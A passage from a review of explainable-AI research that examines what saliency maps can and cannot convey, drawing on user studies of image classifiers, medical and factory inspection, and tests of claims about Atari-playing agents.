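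*Shapley Sets* (2023) contains a similar example with three inputs, $X_1+2X_2X_3$. When all three are 1 and their averages are 0, each gets the same Shapley value, yet changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ affects the output twice as much as changing $X_1$. The problem also arises in ordinary forecasting, such as a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather, which Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) mention in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. If the model reacts more strongly to wind on cold days, the values for wind and temperature each reflect both inputs, and nobody can detect this from the values alone.

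Now suppose the player stands beside the box with the switch off, so $f$ outputs 0, and wants to know why the push fails. Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a value of zero. The switch gets zero because it has the same value in the input and the baseline, and the player's position gets zero because it makes no difference while the switch is off. Occlusion also gives zero for both, since setting either input to zero leaves the output at 0. But the plain gradient is (0, 1), which identifies the switch, because turning it on would raise the output. The simplest method gives the only useful map in this case, although on a real network the gradient could also vanish if the function were flat near the input.

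People do misread zeros in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on a measure of survival. But an input can have a value of zero and still matter. The switch gets a value of zero when it is off, yet turning it on would raise the output from 0 to 1.

A better baseline solves part of the problem. If the baseline is the board with the switch on, Integrated Gradients gives the switch a value of −1 and the player's position 0, which correctly identifies what went wrong. But whoever chooses this baseline must already know, or guess, that the same board with the switch on would have worked. The same baseline gives −1/2 and 0 for $g$, so the two maps look the same once the program rescales them, and the user still can't tell whether the switch is necessary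 or only helpful.

Some attribution methods can reveal how inputs work together. Butler and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives each input a value, and the second divides that value among all the inputs, so the result includes a value for every pair. For our programs, the value that links the player's position and the switch is 1/4 under $f$, 0 under $g$ and −1/4 under $h$, so it distinguishes all three.

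The method was tested on an invented formula with eight inputs, some of which worked in pairs or threes. It recovered the right groups from a model fitted to 500 noisy samples. In 416 records of house prices in Taipei, the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude seemed to act jointly.

However, the result is no longer a saliency map, because it assigns values to pairs of inputs rather than to parts of the picture. Butler and colleagues draw it as a network of lines between inputs. This is readable when six inputs predict a house price, but an eight-by-eight Sokoban board has 2,016 pairs of cells and 41,664 groups of three. Somebody would have to summarise these values before a player could use them, most naturally as a rule.

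### What a location leaves open

A saliency map can also highlight a location without showing which property of it matters. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that reads emotions from faces. A map can highlight the eye without showing whether the relevant fact is that the eye is wide open or that the lid is tightened. Likewise, the switch cell is equally bright in the map whether it matters that the switch is on or that it is off.

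Some properties of an image have no particular location. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives contrast and lighting as examples. If a program fails to recognise a horse because the whole photograph is too dark, there is no particular region for a saliency map to highlight.

Absent features are harder still for a saliency map to show. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert would identify a green metallic sweat bee. The head and thorax are green and there is pollen on the hind legs, but the body is not fuzzy and the hind legs do not have dense hair. The two absent features are as much a part of the rule as the two present ones, but occlusion cannot reveal them, because covering the hind legs in an image does not show the model what they would look like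 with dense hair.

A missing feature sometimes has a location in the image. A map could highlight the bee's hind legs because they lack dense hair, but the pollen is there too, and a beginner would almost certainly think of the pollen. In an example from Rabold and colleagues, a program classifies someone as not a terrorist because he is holding a flower and not a weapon. A map might highlight the flower, which would make it look like evidence of innocence. Maps with negative values don't solve this, because they mark things in the picture that count against a class, not missing things that would have counted for it.

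The problem is most visible when a program misses an object. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that when a program misses a horse, the map of its evidence for "horse" is often nearly empty. The user wants to know what was missing, but an empty map is consistent with any explanation.

A map also gives each part its own value, so it cannot show that the arrangement of the parts matters. In one of Rabold and colleagues' examples, a building with three windows side by side is a house, and one with three windows on top of each other is a tower. Highlighting the three windows would fit either label. They also trained a small network to recognise pictures in which a green square lies to the left of a blue one. The network gave two such pictures scores of about 90% and 94%, and a picture that broke the rule 0.3%. A map that highlighted both squares would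 be correct, but it would also fit a network that only checked whether both colours were there.

In one system, a program swapped pairs of squares in a picture and ran the network again to see whether its answer changed. From seven versions of the picture, a second program derived the rule "green is left of blue". *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) describes a later system that computes spatial relations between highlighted regions and turns them into rules, for example to separate teapots from vases. Both systems use a kind of saliency map to select which parts of a picture to examine, but they find the relation in a further step.

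In a task with many decisions, the reason for an action is often something that would happen later. Suppose a Sokoban agent does not push a box along a wall because the box would end up in a corner and could never be moved out. A saliency map can highlight the corner, but it cannot show that the box would get stuck there, because it only marks parts of the current board. Mapping the agent's estimate of its future reward, as Greydanus and colleagues did, helps only a little. It shows which parts of the current image affect the estimate, but not which event the agent has learned to avoid.

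Goals have the same problem. A bright cell could be a place the agent is heading for or one it is avoiding, especially if the method discards the sign of the values. An observer who knows the aim is to get the box onto the target can usually guess which. But if the observer is wrong about the goal, the map does little to correct the mistake.

"The switch must be on" and "a push loses 10 points if the switch is off" are both short sentences, but no arrangement of bright and dark cells in a saliency map distinguishes them. A well-trained agent may visit the switch first both in the version of the switch game where an early push ends the game and in the version where it loses 10 points instead of 1, and a map of its decision may highlight the same cell. But in the first version, a player must make the detour to the switch however long it is. In the second, the right choice depends on the distance.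 If each extra move loses 1 point and the box needs only one push, a detour of four moves saves five points, while a detour of twelve moves loses three.

### Maps that answer "why not"

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil. For example, whether a house's windows are worth mentioning depends on whether the listener thought the house might be a tower or a garden shed. An ordinary saliency map doesn't account for the foil, but a contrastive map is supposed to, typically by explaining the difference between two classes' scores instead of one class's score.

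Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort maps by the question they answer. Their taxonomy has two axes, reference frame ("Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and granularity ("Why husky?" or "Why dog?"). Some questions fall in between, such as "Why a sports car and not any other car?" They argue that a map can mislead a reader who has the wrong question in mind. For example, a patch of fur may separate huskies from shih-tzus but have nothing to do with why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

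They also propose a contrastive version of the deletion measure. For "Why a sports car and not a convertible?", a program blacks out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and tracks the gap between the network's probabilities for the two classes. If the map has found what separates the classes, blacking out those features should move the network's prediction towards the alternative. On a large standard set of photographs and one common convolutional network, the best method, Iterated Integrated Attributions, scored 25.07, Grad-CAM 22.64, SHAP 15.91 and Integrated Gradients 13.48. The researchers had adapted some of the methods to contrastive questions.

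Three of the four authors also helped to invent Iterated Integrated Attributions, the method that scored best on their own measure. It came only third on an older contrastive measure, which they take as a sign that the older measure is flawed. They may be right, since they give independent reasons for distrusting it, but someone else needs to confirm the ranking. The more important finding for this report is that existing methods can be used to answer a contrastive question at all.

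Contrastive maps answer part of the objection. If a contrastive map of the sports car brightened the roof, anyone who knows that convertibles have folding roofs would understand it at once. An ordinary map might instead brighten the wheels and the bonnet, which sports cars and convertibles both have.

But the foil in these maps must be a class the network already scores. Elisha and colleagues use the second most probable class from the same group as the predicted class, whether or not any user would have thought of it. A user who asks why an animal is not a mule gets no map if the network has no output for mules.

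The restriction matters much more for sequences of actions. The player in the switch game has eight actions, and an agent's network might score each one. A map could then be used to answer "Why step left and not push?" by explaining the difference between two scores. However, people often want to compare whole plans, as in "Why not push the box first and deal with the switch later?" There are more than a billion sequences of ten actions, and a network that scores single actions has no output for any of them. In the explanation system that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, users typically ask why the agent chose its plan over the one they expected.

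Even a contrastive map of two actions shows only where the difference between them comes from. A map for "Why not push?" would ideally highlight the switch cell both in the version of the game where the switch must be on and in the version where the push is allowed but carries a higher penalty.

### How heavy is the load?

A single map often doesn't show the rule, but people may still be able to learn it by looking at several maps. The program with two inputs has only four possible boards, and anyone who sees its output on all four knows the rule, even without the maps.

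The number of boards doubles with each added yes/no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024 boards. But a person who can choose which boards to see would not need all of them. If she has one board on which the push works and suspects that it needs several conditions at once, she can switch off one condition at a time and see whether the push still works. If the rule is a simple list of requirements, eleven boards are enough to find them all.

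Someone who can only watch is much worse off. A well-trained agent always turns the switch on before it pushes, so the observer may see hundreds of maps with a bright switch cell and never see a push with the switch off, the case that would reveal what the switch does. That information is missing from the whole series of maps as well as from each one. Fifty moves on an eight-by-eight board also produce 3,200 values to look through, and most people would probably give up or guess.

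Kambhampati and colleagues assert that the mental load is intolerable, but they do not measure it. They suggest that humans perhaps developed a symbolic language to avoid it. This guess is plausible but rather weak evidence, because language also lets people talk about things that are out of sight, give orders and pass on gossip, and any of these might explain its origin instead. Testing the claim about load directly would require giving people the same information in both forms and comparing their speed, mistakes and tiredness.

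The claim also does not hold for every kind of raw signal. Most people would rather watch someone tie a bow than read instructions for it. Sreedharan and colleagues themselves describe research on robots that move so that an observer can tell where they are going, without any shared vocabulary. Trajectories work well here because the observer wants to know about a movement, but they are a poor way to convey a rule, such as that a robot is not allowed in a room on Tuesdays.

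How much of an explanation a person needs in symbols also depends on what they already know. A player who learned the switch rule but forgot it doesn't need it spelled out. If a program highlights the switch cell after a failed push, she will understand immediately, probably faster than by rereading the rule. Sreedharan and colleagues note that people who have worked together for a long time need fewer explanations and may collaborate almost without words. The argument from mental load is therefore strongest for people who are new to a task or misunderstand its rules.

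This defence of pointing works only if the map points at the right thing. On the board with the switch off, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to zero leave the switch cell dark, and even the most experienced player would learn nothing from that. A person who already knows the rule still needs a map made with a suitable method and baseline.

### What symbols leave out

Rules also leave out information. In a rule about bees, "pollen on the hind legs" is either true or false, but an entomologist looking at the photograph sees how much pollen there is and how it sits on the leg, and may rely on details she has no word for. Telling a beginner that a bee lacks dense hair on its hind legs is also useless if he has never seen a bee that has it. Mirhaji and colleagues therefore combine each rule with pictures. Their system highlights the features that are present in the photograph, and illustrates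 the missing ones by highlighting them in a photograph of another bee.

A symbolic explanation also needs grounding, the link between a concept and the data in which the system detects it. Kambhampati and colleagues expect this link to be noisy at best. Suppose a rule uses four concepts, like the one for the green metallic sweat bee, and the program detects each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. Otherwise, the explanation may include a false claim about the picture with no sign of doubt. Mirhaji and colleagues address this by measuring how often each detector is wrong and giving less weight to the unreliable ones.

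A rule may also be the wrong kind of thing to attribute to a network. The system built by Mirhaji and colleagues selects the expert's rule that best fits the classifier's predictions, and they state explicitly that this rule does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision. Such a rule may satisfy someone who wants to learn about bees. A saliency map would better serve someone who wants to catch the network relying on background colour, because the map is computed from the network, provided the method is faithful. Explanations in the form of rules can therefore be more informative but less faithful, and the user may not notice the lower faithfulness because the rule sounds reasonable.

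Kambhampati and colleagues want systems to offer symbols in addition to images, videos and demonstrations, and they leave open whether the system should use symbols in its own reasoning. This position is much easier to defend than a proposal to replace maps with symbols, because it only requires that pointing alone is not enough. Evidence that a map helped somebody therefore refutes them only if the task depended on a rule the person did not know.

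Saliency maps can also be useful within symbolic explanation, because the system's stock of concepts will usually be incomplete. For example, a system might detect boxes, walls and targets but have no concept for the switch being on. When a player asks why a push failed, it cannot explain the failure in the terms it has. It could then highlight the part of the board that seems to matter, and the player might look at the bright cell and supply the missing concept. The map saves the player from searching the whole board, but the player has to name the relevant property because the map cannot.

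This works only if the person has a concept to supply. Kambhampati and colleagues recognise that a system much better than people at some task may rely on patterns nobody has a word for. They cite research on the chess concepts that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, acquired in training. In such cases the system would have to teach the person a new concept before using it in an explanation, probably starting by pointing at examples.

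## How saliency maps affect people who judge images

A saliency map can help the person looking at it even if it leaves out the rule behind a decision. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare how well people do a task with and without maps. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, from 52 publications found in a February 2024 literature search. She left out studies that only asked people how much they liked or trusted the maps, because she wanted to know what people could do with them, such as label pictures accurately or notice that a program was relying on the wrong evidence.

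### Counting the results

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared giving people maps with giving them no explanation. Among these, 26 (55.3%) reported a benefit, 33 (70.2%) reported no effect and 14 (29.8%) reported that the maps made people perform worse. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. For example, a study counts in all three groups if maps raised accuracy on some pictures, lowered it on others and made no difference to speed.

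Müller warns against making too much of these percentages, because they show only that an outcome occurred, not how large or consistent it was. A study that finds a benefit overall and a harm in one condition adds one to each count. She also included studies with weak methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of how people performed. Some of the null results probably come from experiments too small to detect an effect, and some of the benefits may be due to chance. Still, the counts show that designers can't assume that adding a saliency map will help.

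Müller finds a clearer pattern when she sorts the studies by task. In an AI-focused task, a person judges or predicts what the AI does, for example whether a classifier will mistake a husky for a wolf. In an image-focused task, the person decides something about the image with the AI's help, for example whether a scan shows a tumour. Slightly over half of the studies used AI-focused tasks, and benefits were more common in those studies. Müller admits that the distinction is hard to draw. In one experiment, people had to say whether a fragment of a picture matched a word. In another, they had to accept or reject an AI's label for a picture. The two tasks have the same structure, but she classed the first as image-focused and the second as AI-focused.

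In both kinds of task, saliency maps helped mainly when success depended on knowing where to look. They helped much less when people could find the right place by themselves but didn't know how to interpret what they saw.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues asked people in three settings to predict which of two classes a classifier would choose for a new picture. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 in each setting after removing uncooperative participants. Each person studied five pictures along with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and then did this twice more with other pictures. Some people saw a saliency map next to each picture they studied, but nobody saw one while predicting, because it might have revealed the answer.

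The first classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on whether the background was snow or grass. It misclassified half of the pictures in the experiment, so participants who knew the animals well had no advantage. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can tell apart only by details such as the veins and margin, not by leaf shape. The third was a standard photograph classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

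The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests. Guessing would give 50%.

| Setting | No map | Eye-catching parts | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 82.6% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 53.7% |

The second column of figures is for people who saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture. A program computed these maps without using the classifier. People who saw them did about as well as people without maps, or slightly worse, so the gains in the other columns don't come merely from having something extra to look at.

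No method was best throughout. Grad-CAM had by far the highest score on the huskies, where the plain gradient hardly helped, but the plain gradient had the highest score on the leaves. Only SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of a picture, gave a statistically significant benefit on both the huskies and the leaves. No method gave a statistically significant benefit on the foxes.

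Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows which regions of an image influence the classifier but not which features in those regions matter. In the husky images, the maps highlight the snow, and anyone who sees this understands the mistake at once. Colin and colleagues tested their idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions looked, the less the maps helped.

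This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The three settings differed in many other ways, including the classifier and how much people already knew about the subject. If the explanation is right, saliency maps have limits even in tasks that involve no stated rule. Telling two foxes apart relies largely on implicit knowledge, and pointing to parts of an image should work best in tasks of that kind.

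Colin and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. The first was that the fox maps were less faithful, but their scores on the deletion measure were not unusual. In the two settings where maps helped, some of the methods that scored best on deletion were among the least useful to people. The second was that the fox maps were too complicated for people to understand. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity by how well a standard program could compress each map, and the fox maps were not unusual on this measure either.

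*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar experiment with a smaller effect. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For every photograph, they could study 12 similar ones with the classifier's answers, and half also saw saliency maps for these examples. People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without maps. This difference is narrowly significant (p = 0.045), but over 14 photographs it is less than one extra correct answer per person.

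Both groups also did worse than they would have by answering "yes" every time. The classifier detected an animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so that strategy would have scored 71%. The participants could not have known this, but their lower scores mean that they had not learned much from the maps about when this classifier detects a cat.

The maps did change what people noticed. The researchers asked participants which features they thought the classifier was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into things a map could highlight, such as legs or a tail, and general properties, such as colour or blur. Things a map could highlight made up 83.9% of the answers when participants saw maps and 54.6% when they didn't. But a person who knows that the legs matter still can't tell how far the classifier's score will fall when tall grass hides them. The maps may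 also have drawn attention away from general properties such as contrast.

Participants were also too optimistic about the classifier, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%. Correcting this kind of optimism seems to be one of the things maps do best. According to Müller, maps in AI-focused tasks usually helped when the AI was wrong, but made no difference or did harm when it was right. One suggested reason is that people assume a picture they find easy must be easy for the AI too. A map that highlights the wrong part of such a picture corrects that assumption.

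In her review, maps help most consistently in tasks like the one with the huskies, in which people look for a bias or a bug. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more willing to recommend a sound one, though they did not reject the biased one outright. Maps helped when a classifier relied on something that was only correlated with the right answer. When engineers had trained it on wrong labels or reset some of its weights, participants mostly ignored the maps and judged the classifier by its answers.

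In interviews, professional developers said they use saliency maps to form and test guesses about what a classifier relies on. But some stopped looking for faults once they found an apparent one in a few images, though it might affect only those images or be one of several.

### Deciding what is in the picture

Most users of an image classifier want to know what a picture shows rather than study the classifier, and Müller found much less evidence that maps help with this. People labelling everyday objects did no better with maps, presumably because they could already recognise the objects. Two studies reported a benefit on easy pictures, but both measured it against random guessing. In one of them, by Kim and colleagues, participants saw four possible answers called "class 1" to "class 4", each with its own map. Only the maps distinguished the answers, so doing better than chance is weak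 evidence of a benefit.

Maps were no more useful when the pictures were harder to judge. In a study by Chu and colleagues, participants estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Maps did not make the estimates more accurate, and deliberately distorted maps did not make them less accurate. One explanation is that everybody already knows that wrinkles are a sign of age and where to find them, and the difficult part is turning wrinkles into a number of years. Maps also did not help laypeople name similar breeds of dog, or experts recognise mines in sonar images.

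Maps may also fail simply because the highlighted part doesn't contain what a person needs. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* by blacking out all but the most important 5% of a photograph. Participants read a word such as "lighthouse", then decided as quickly as they could whether the visible part came from a picture of that thing.

The researchers chose the visible part in four ways. Two used data from an earlier experiment, in which they tracked people's eye movements ("implicit" attention) and asked them to draw around the relevant area ("explicit" attention). The terms refer here to how the researchers recorded attention, not to what a person can state. The other two ways used Grad-CAM and XRAI, which computes Integrated Gradients and then combines the values over whole regions of the picture.

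They also used three types of picture. A single object defined the lighthouses and windmills. The offices and dining rooms all contained tables and chairs, so people had to go by how the objects related to each other. The look of the whole scene defined the deserts and wheat fields. The table shows how often the 24 participants in the second experiment were wrong. In this experiment, a false label always named the other class of the same type, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

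| Type of picture | Eye movements | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Landscapes | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM did badly on objects but as well as the human selections on indoor scenes, and XRAI did the reverse. Judging from the pictures, this may be because of which parts of the image each method kept. Grad-CAM often kept the foot of a lighthouse and hid the top, which is the part people recognise. In dining rooms it tended to keep the dishes on the table. XRAI tended to keep areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a switched-off monitor, which looks like a dark rectangle without its surroundings.

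Müller's review cites this experiment as evidence that maps are easier to use when a single object defines the class than when a relation or a whole scene does. The XRAI results fit this claim, but Grad-CAM had its lowest error rate on indoor scenes. It is safer to conclude that usefulness depends on the combination of method and picture type. The experiment also differs from ordinary use, where a radiologist with a heatmap can still see the rest of the scan. When the whole picture stays visible, a badly placed map may matter less, as the distorted maps of faces did.

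The most encouraging results for image-focused tasks come from teaching. In studies by Mac Aodha and colleagues and by Wang and Vasconcelos, people learned to tell similar categories apart with feedback that included saliency maps, and they were more accurate in a later test. The results for leaves in the study by Colin and colleagues are similar, because people could learn the classifier's strategy from maps and then apply it without them.

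In each of these cases, the telling feature is in one place and looks different in the two categories, but a beginner wouldn't think to look at it. Once a map draws attention to it, the learner can see the difference without having it described. With several examples, the learner can also work out which property of the highlighted spot matters.

Puri and colleagues gave experienced chess players puzzles and showed them maps of the important pieces and squares before they chose a move. One kind of map helped considerably, but two others made them do worse by highlighting too much or too little.

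### Agreeing with a wrong answer

In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the AI was right, which is the opposite of the pattern in AI-focused tasks. This makes sense given how people use the maps. Someone checking the AI benefits from a map that exposes a mistake, but someone reading a scan uses the map to find evidence. If the AI is wrong, the map directs her to evidence for the wrong answer, and she usually doesn't know whether the AI is right.

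Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. When a map highlights a sensible part of the picture, people tend to conclude that the AI's answer is correct. But a classifier can base its answer on the right part of a bird and still name the wrong species, so good maps can mislead people more than bad ones. In a study by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed maps that were easy to interpret led people to accept the AI's answers whether or not they were correct.

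Cau and colleagues found that saliency maps made people agree more with predictions the AI was unsure about and less with predictions it was confident about. This is worse than a uniform increase in trust, because the AI's confidence is often a fair guide to whether it is right. Showing people the AI's confidence as a plain number did not have this effect.

Saliency maps can mislead doctors too. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps improved physicians' diagnoses when the patient had the disease, but led some physicians to report disease in healthy patients. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends partly on how common the disease is. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients have it, and with maps, doctors identify ten percentage points more of the sick patients but misdiagnose five percentage points more of the healthy ones. They would then find five more cases and misdiagnose about 48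 more healthy people. The same maps would look much better in an experiment where half of the images show the disease.

Two other medical studies in the review, by Jin and colleagues and by Jungmann and colleagues, found that maps usually did not help experts. Jungmann and colleagues found an improvement when they showed the maps together with the AI's prediction and its confidence, but the prediction may have caused most of that improvement. Very few studies checked whether a person with a map does better than the AI alone. In those studies, the person usually did no better, or the results were mixed.

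Müller compares these results with older research on visual inspection, in which a system marks where it suspects a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Correct marks reliably improved performance, while wrong marks made people miss real targets and report false ones. She thinks saliency maps might work equally well when the task is to find something. She had to exclude the studies that could have tested this, because they compared people who had both the AI's help and the maps with people who had neither.

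### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in a later paper, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They ran two experiments with people who inspect images for a living. They gave every participant the AI's score for each image and gave a random half a heatmap as well, so any difference between the groups should come from the heatmap. They call the score alone "black-box AI". They also registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding participants in advance, which few studies in this field do.

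The first experiment took place in a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers had about ten seconds per image to approve or reject 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect, such as a missing component. The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect but that the AI could be wrong. Some workers also saw a heatmap, which marked the areas where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. They performed 7.7 percentage points better than workers who saw only the score (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), across 9,600 assessments.

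In the second experiment, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. Lesions are often small and easy to overlook. The radiologists had more time per image than the factory workers and could enlarge the images. Across 5,650 assessments, those with heatmaps did 4.7 points better (1.1 to 8.3) than those without.

This is good evidence that a heatmap can help experts with realistic work, and it fits Müller's expectation about tasks that consist of finding something. A factory worker already knows what a proper circuit board looks like, so once the heatmap directs him to the right corner, he can see that a component is missing. He doesn't need to know how the AI detected the fault. With only a score of 60, he would have to search the whole board in ten seconds.

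Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The AI's accuracy suggests that the first effect was important in the factory. The AI detected 92.9% of the defects and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which is the average of its success rates on defective and faultless boards. It therefore missed two defects and raised three false alarms among the 200 boards. Even if every worker had repeated all five errors without heatmaps and corrected all five with them, the workers' balanced accuracy would have risen by less than five points. A good part of the 7.7-point gain therefore probably came from workers accepting correct AI verdicts that they would otherwise have rejected.

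That is a real benefit for the factory. But other studies describe increased agreement with the AI as over-reliance, and it can be hard to tell a benefit from over-reliance when the AI is nearly always right. The radiologists' AI was weaker. It found only five of the seven lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, so the gain in that experiment is somewhat more reassuring. Seven lesions are few, though, and a hospital would want to see the result repeated on a larger set.

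The two experiments also didn't test whether heatmaps help with the part of the job that depends on stated rules. The workers had to decide whether a board was faulty, but not which repair the company's procedures call for. A radiologist who has found a nodule still has to apply a guideline about its size.

### Ratings and performance

Surveys of what users like are much easier to run than experiments of this kind, but can be a poor guide to performance. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured both preferences and performance in 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one of LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. For each of 12 classes of photograph, they studied three examples with maps and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. They then predicted which of six further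 photographs it would label correctly.

| Method | Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | Wrong predictions about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM's lead was small but statistically significant, except over Guided Backpropagation on single photographs. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the maps or their trust in them, so a questionnaire alone would have given no reason to choose one method over another.

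The company would have chosen a different method if it had relied on mathematical measures. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven measures that Kares and colleagues calculated, including deletion, even though Adebayo and colleagues had shown that its maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomized. Kares and colleagues had also predicted that people would do best with it. We can use their experiment to rank the three methods, but not to determine whether any of them helped, because it had no group without maps.

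Ratings can be informative. When Müller, Thoß and colleagues asked 32 of their participants how well each visible fragment depicted its class, the answers largely matched the error rates. People gave Grad-CAM low marks for objects and XRAI low marks for indoor scenes. But these participants knew the correct label and had just spent 20 minutes or more trying to recognise the same fragments, so they had much more information than someone who rates a map before using it.

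Surgeons rely on both implicit and explicit knowledge, since they recognise an artery by eye and can state why they must not cut it. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons who use a small camera to remove tumours from the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. These tumours lie close to vital nerves and blood vessels, and researchers have built a program that outlines such structures on the video. The surgeons saw one still image with these outlines and five possible additions to it. They rated the additions on statements such as "this explanatory technique is useful to my surgical or educational goals", with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement.

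| Addition | What it tells the surgeon | Average of all statements | Shows how accurate the AI is | Useful to my goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the AI is about each part of an outline | 4.18 | 4.32 | 3.96 |
| Certainty score | How sure it is about each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the image resembles those used in training | 3.80 | 4.11 | 3.70 |
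| Nearest neighbours | The two most similar training images | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
| Saliency map | Which regions mattered most to the AI | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.38 |

The saliency map has the lowest average, but the difference is statistically significant only for the two certainty displays, so it may be level with the similarity score and the nearest neighbours. The surgeons also ranked the additions and the plain outlines by preference. They clearly preferred both certainty displays to the outlines alone, but the difference between the saliency map and the outlines alone was not significant (p = 0.071).

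The survey did not measure whether any of the additions helps a surgeon identify an artery. The surgeons also saw an image that Khan and colleagues had coloured by hand in a plausible way, not a real saliency map, with a written explanation of what the colours would mean. The researchers did this because they wanted opinions on the idea rather than on a particular method. Surgeons might rate real maps lower if they looked messier, or higher if they revealed a mistake in the outlines.

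The ratings indicate that surgeons want to know whether to believe the AI's outline of the artery, because the displays they liked best address that question directly. The outline already shows where the AI places the artery, so a saliency map that highlights the same area adds little. A map would help surgeons judge the outline only if they could tell from the highlighted regions that the AI had made a mistake.

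## How saliency maps affect people who follow an agent's decisions

A factory worker using a heatmap judges each circuit board separately. An agent that plays a game or steers a taxi makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The reason for a decision may therefore not be visible in the current image. A taxi may avoid the station because it found a long queue of taxis there ten minutes ago, or drive through empty streets because a concert across town is about to end. The reason may also be a rule of the environment, as in the switch game.

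People who watch an agent may also want to know its overall strategy, or which of two agents is better. A saliency map covers only one moment, so the viewer must look at many maps and think of a strategy that would explain them all.

### Testing stories about Atari agents

Researchers read strategies into saliency maps too. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. One such explanation was that an agent in a racing game had recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race. Only three of the 46 claims had any further experimental evidence.

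Some of the claims are hard to test. One claim is that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. They recommend stating such claims in three parts: what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. Someone can then change the game and check whether the claim still holds.

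Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself using ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a researcher can move an object or alter the score and let the game draw the new screen. Blurring part of the screen, by contrast, creates an image the game could never produce. The researchers trained agents on two games and made three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, on blurring and on covering whole objects.

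The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Once there is a gap through the wall, the ball can get behind it and destroy the upper rows. According to a well-known story, Breakout agents learn to aim for such a "tunnel", and this agent's saliency map was bright there. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. But the tunnel became brighter when they moved it right and dimmer when they moved it left. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

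This is good evidence that the bright patch did not represent tunnels in general. It is weaker evidence about the original tunnel, because the agent may have learned to aim at gaps in one part of the wall. Also, the test measured how bright the tunnel was on the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball.

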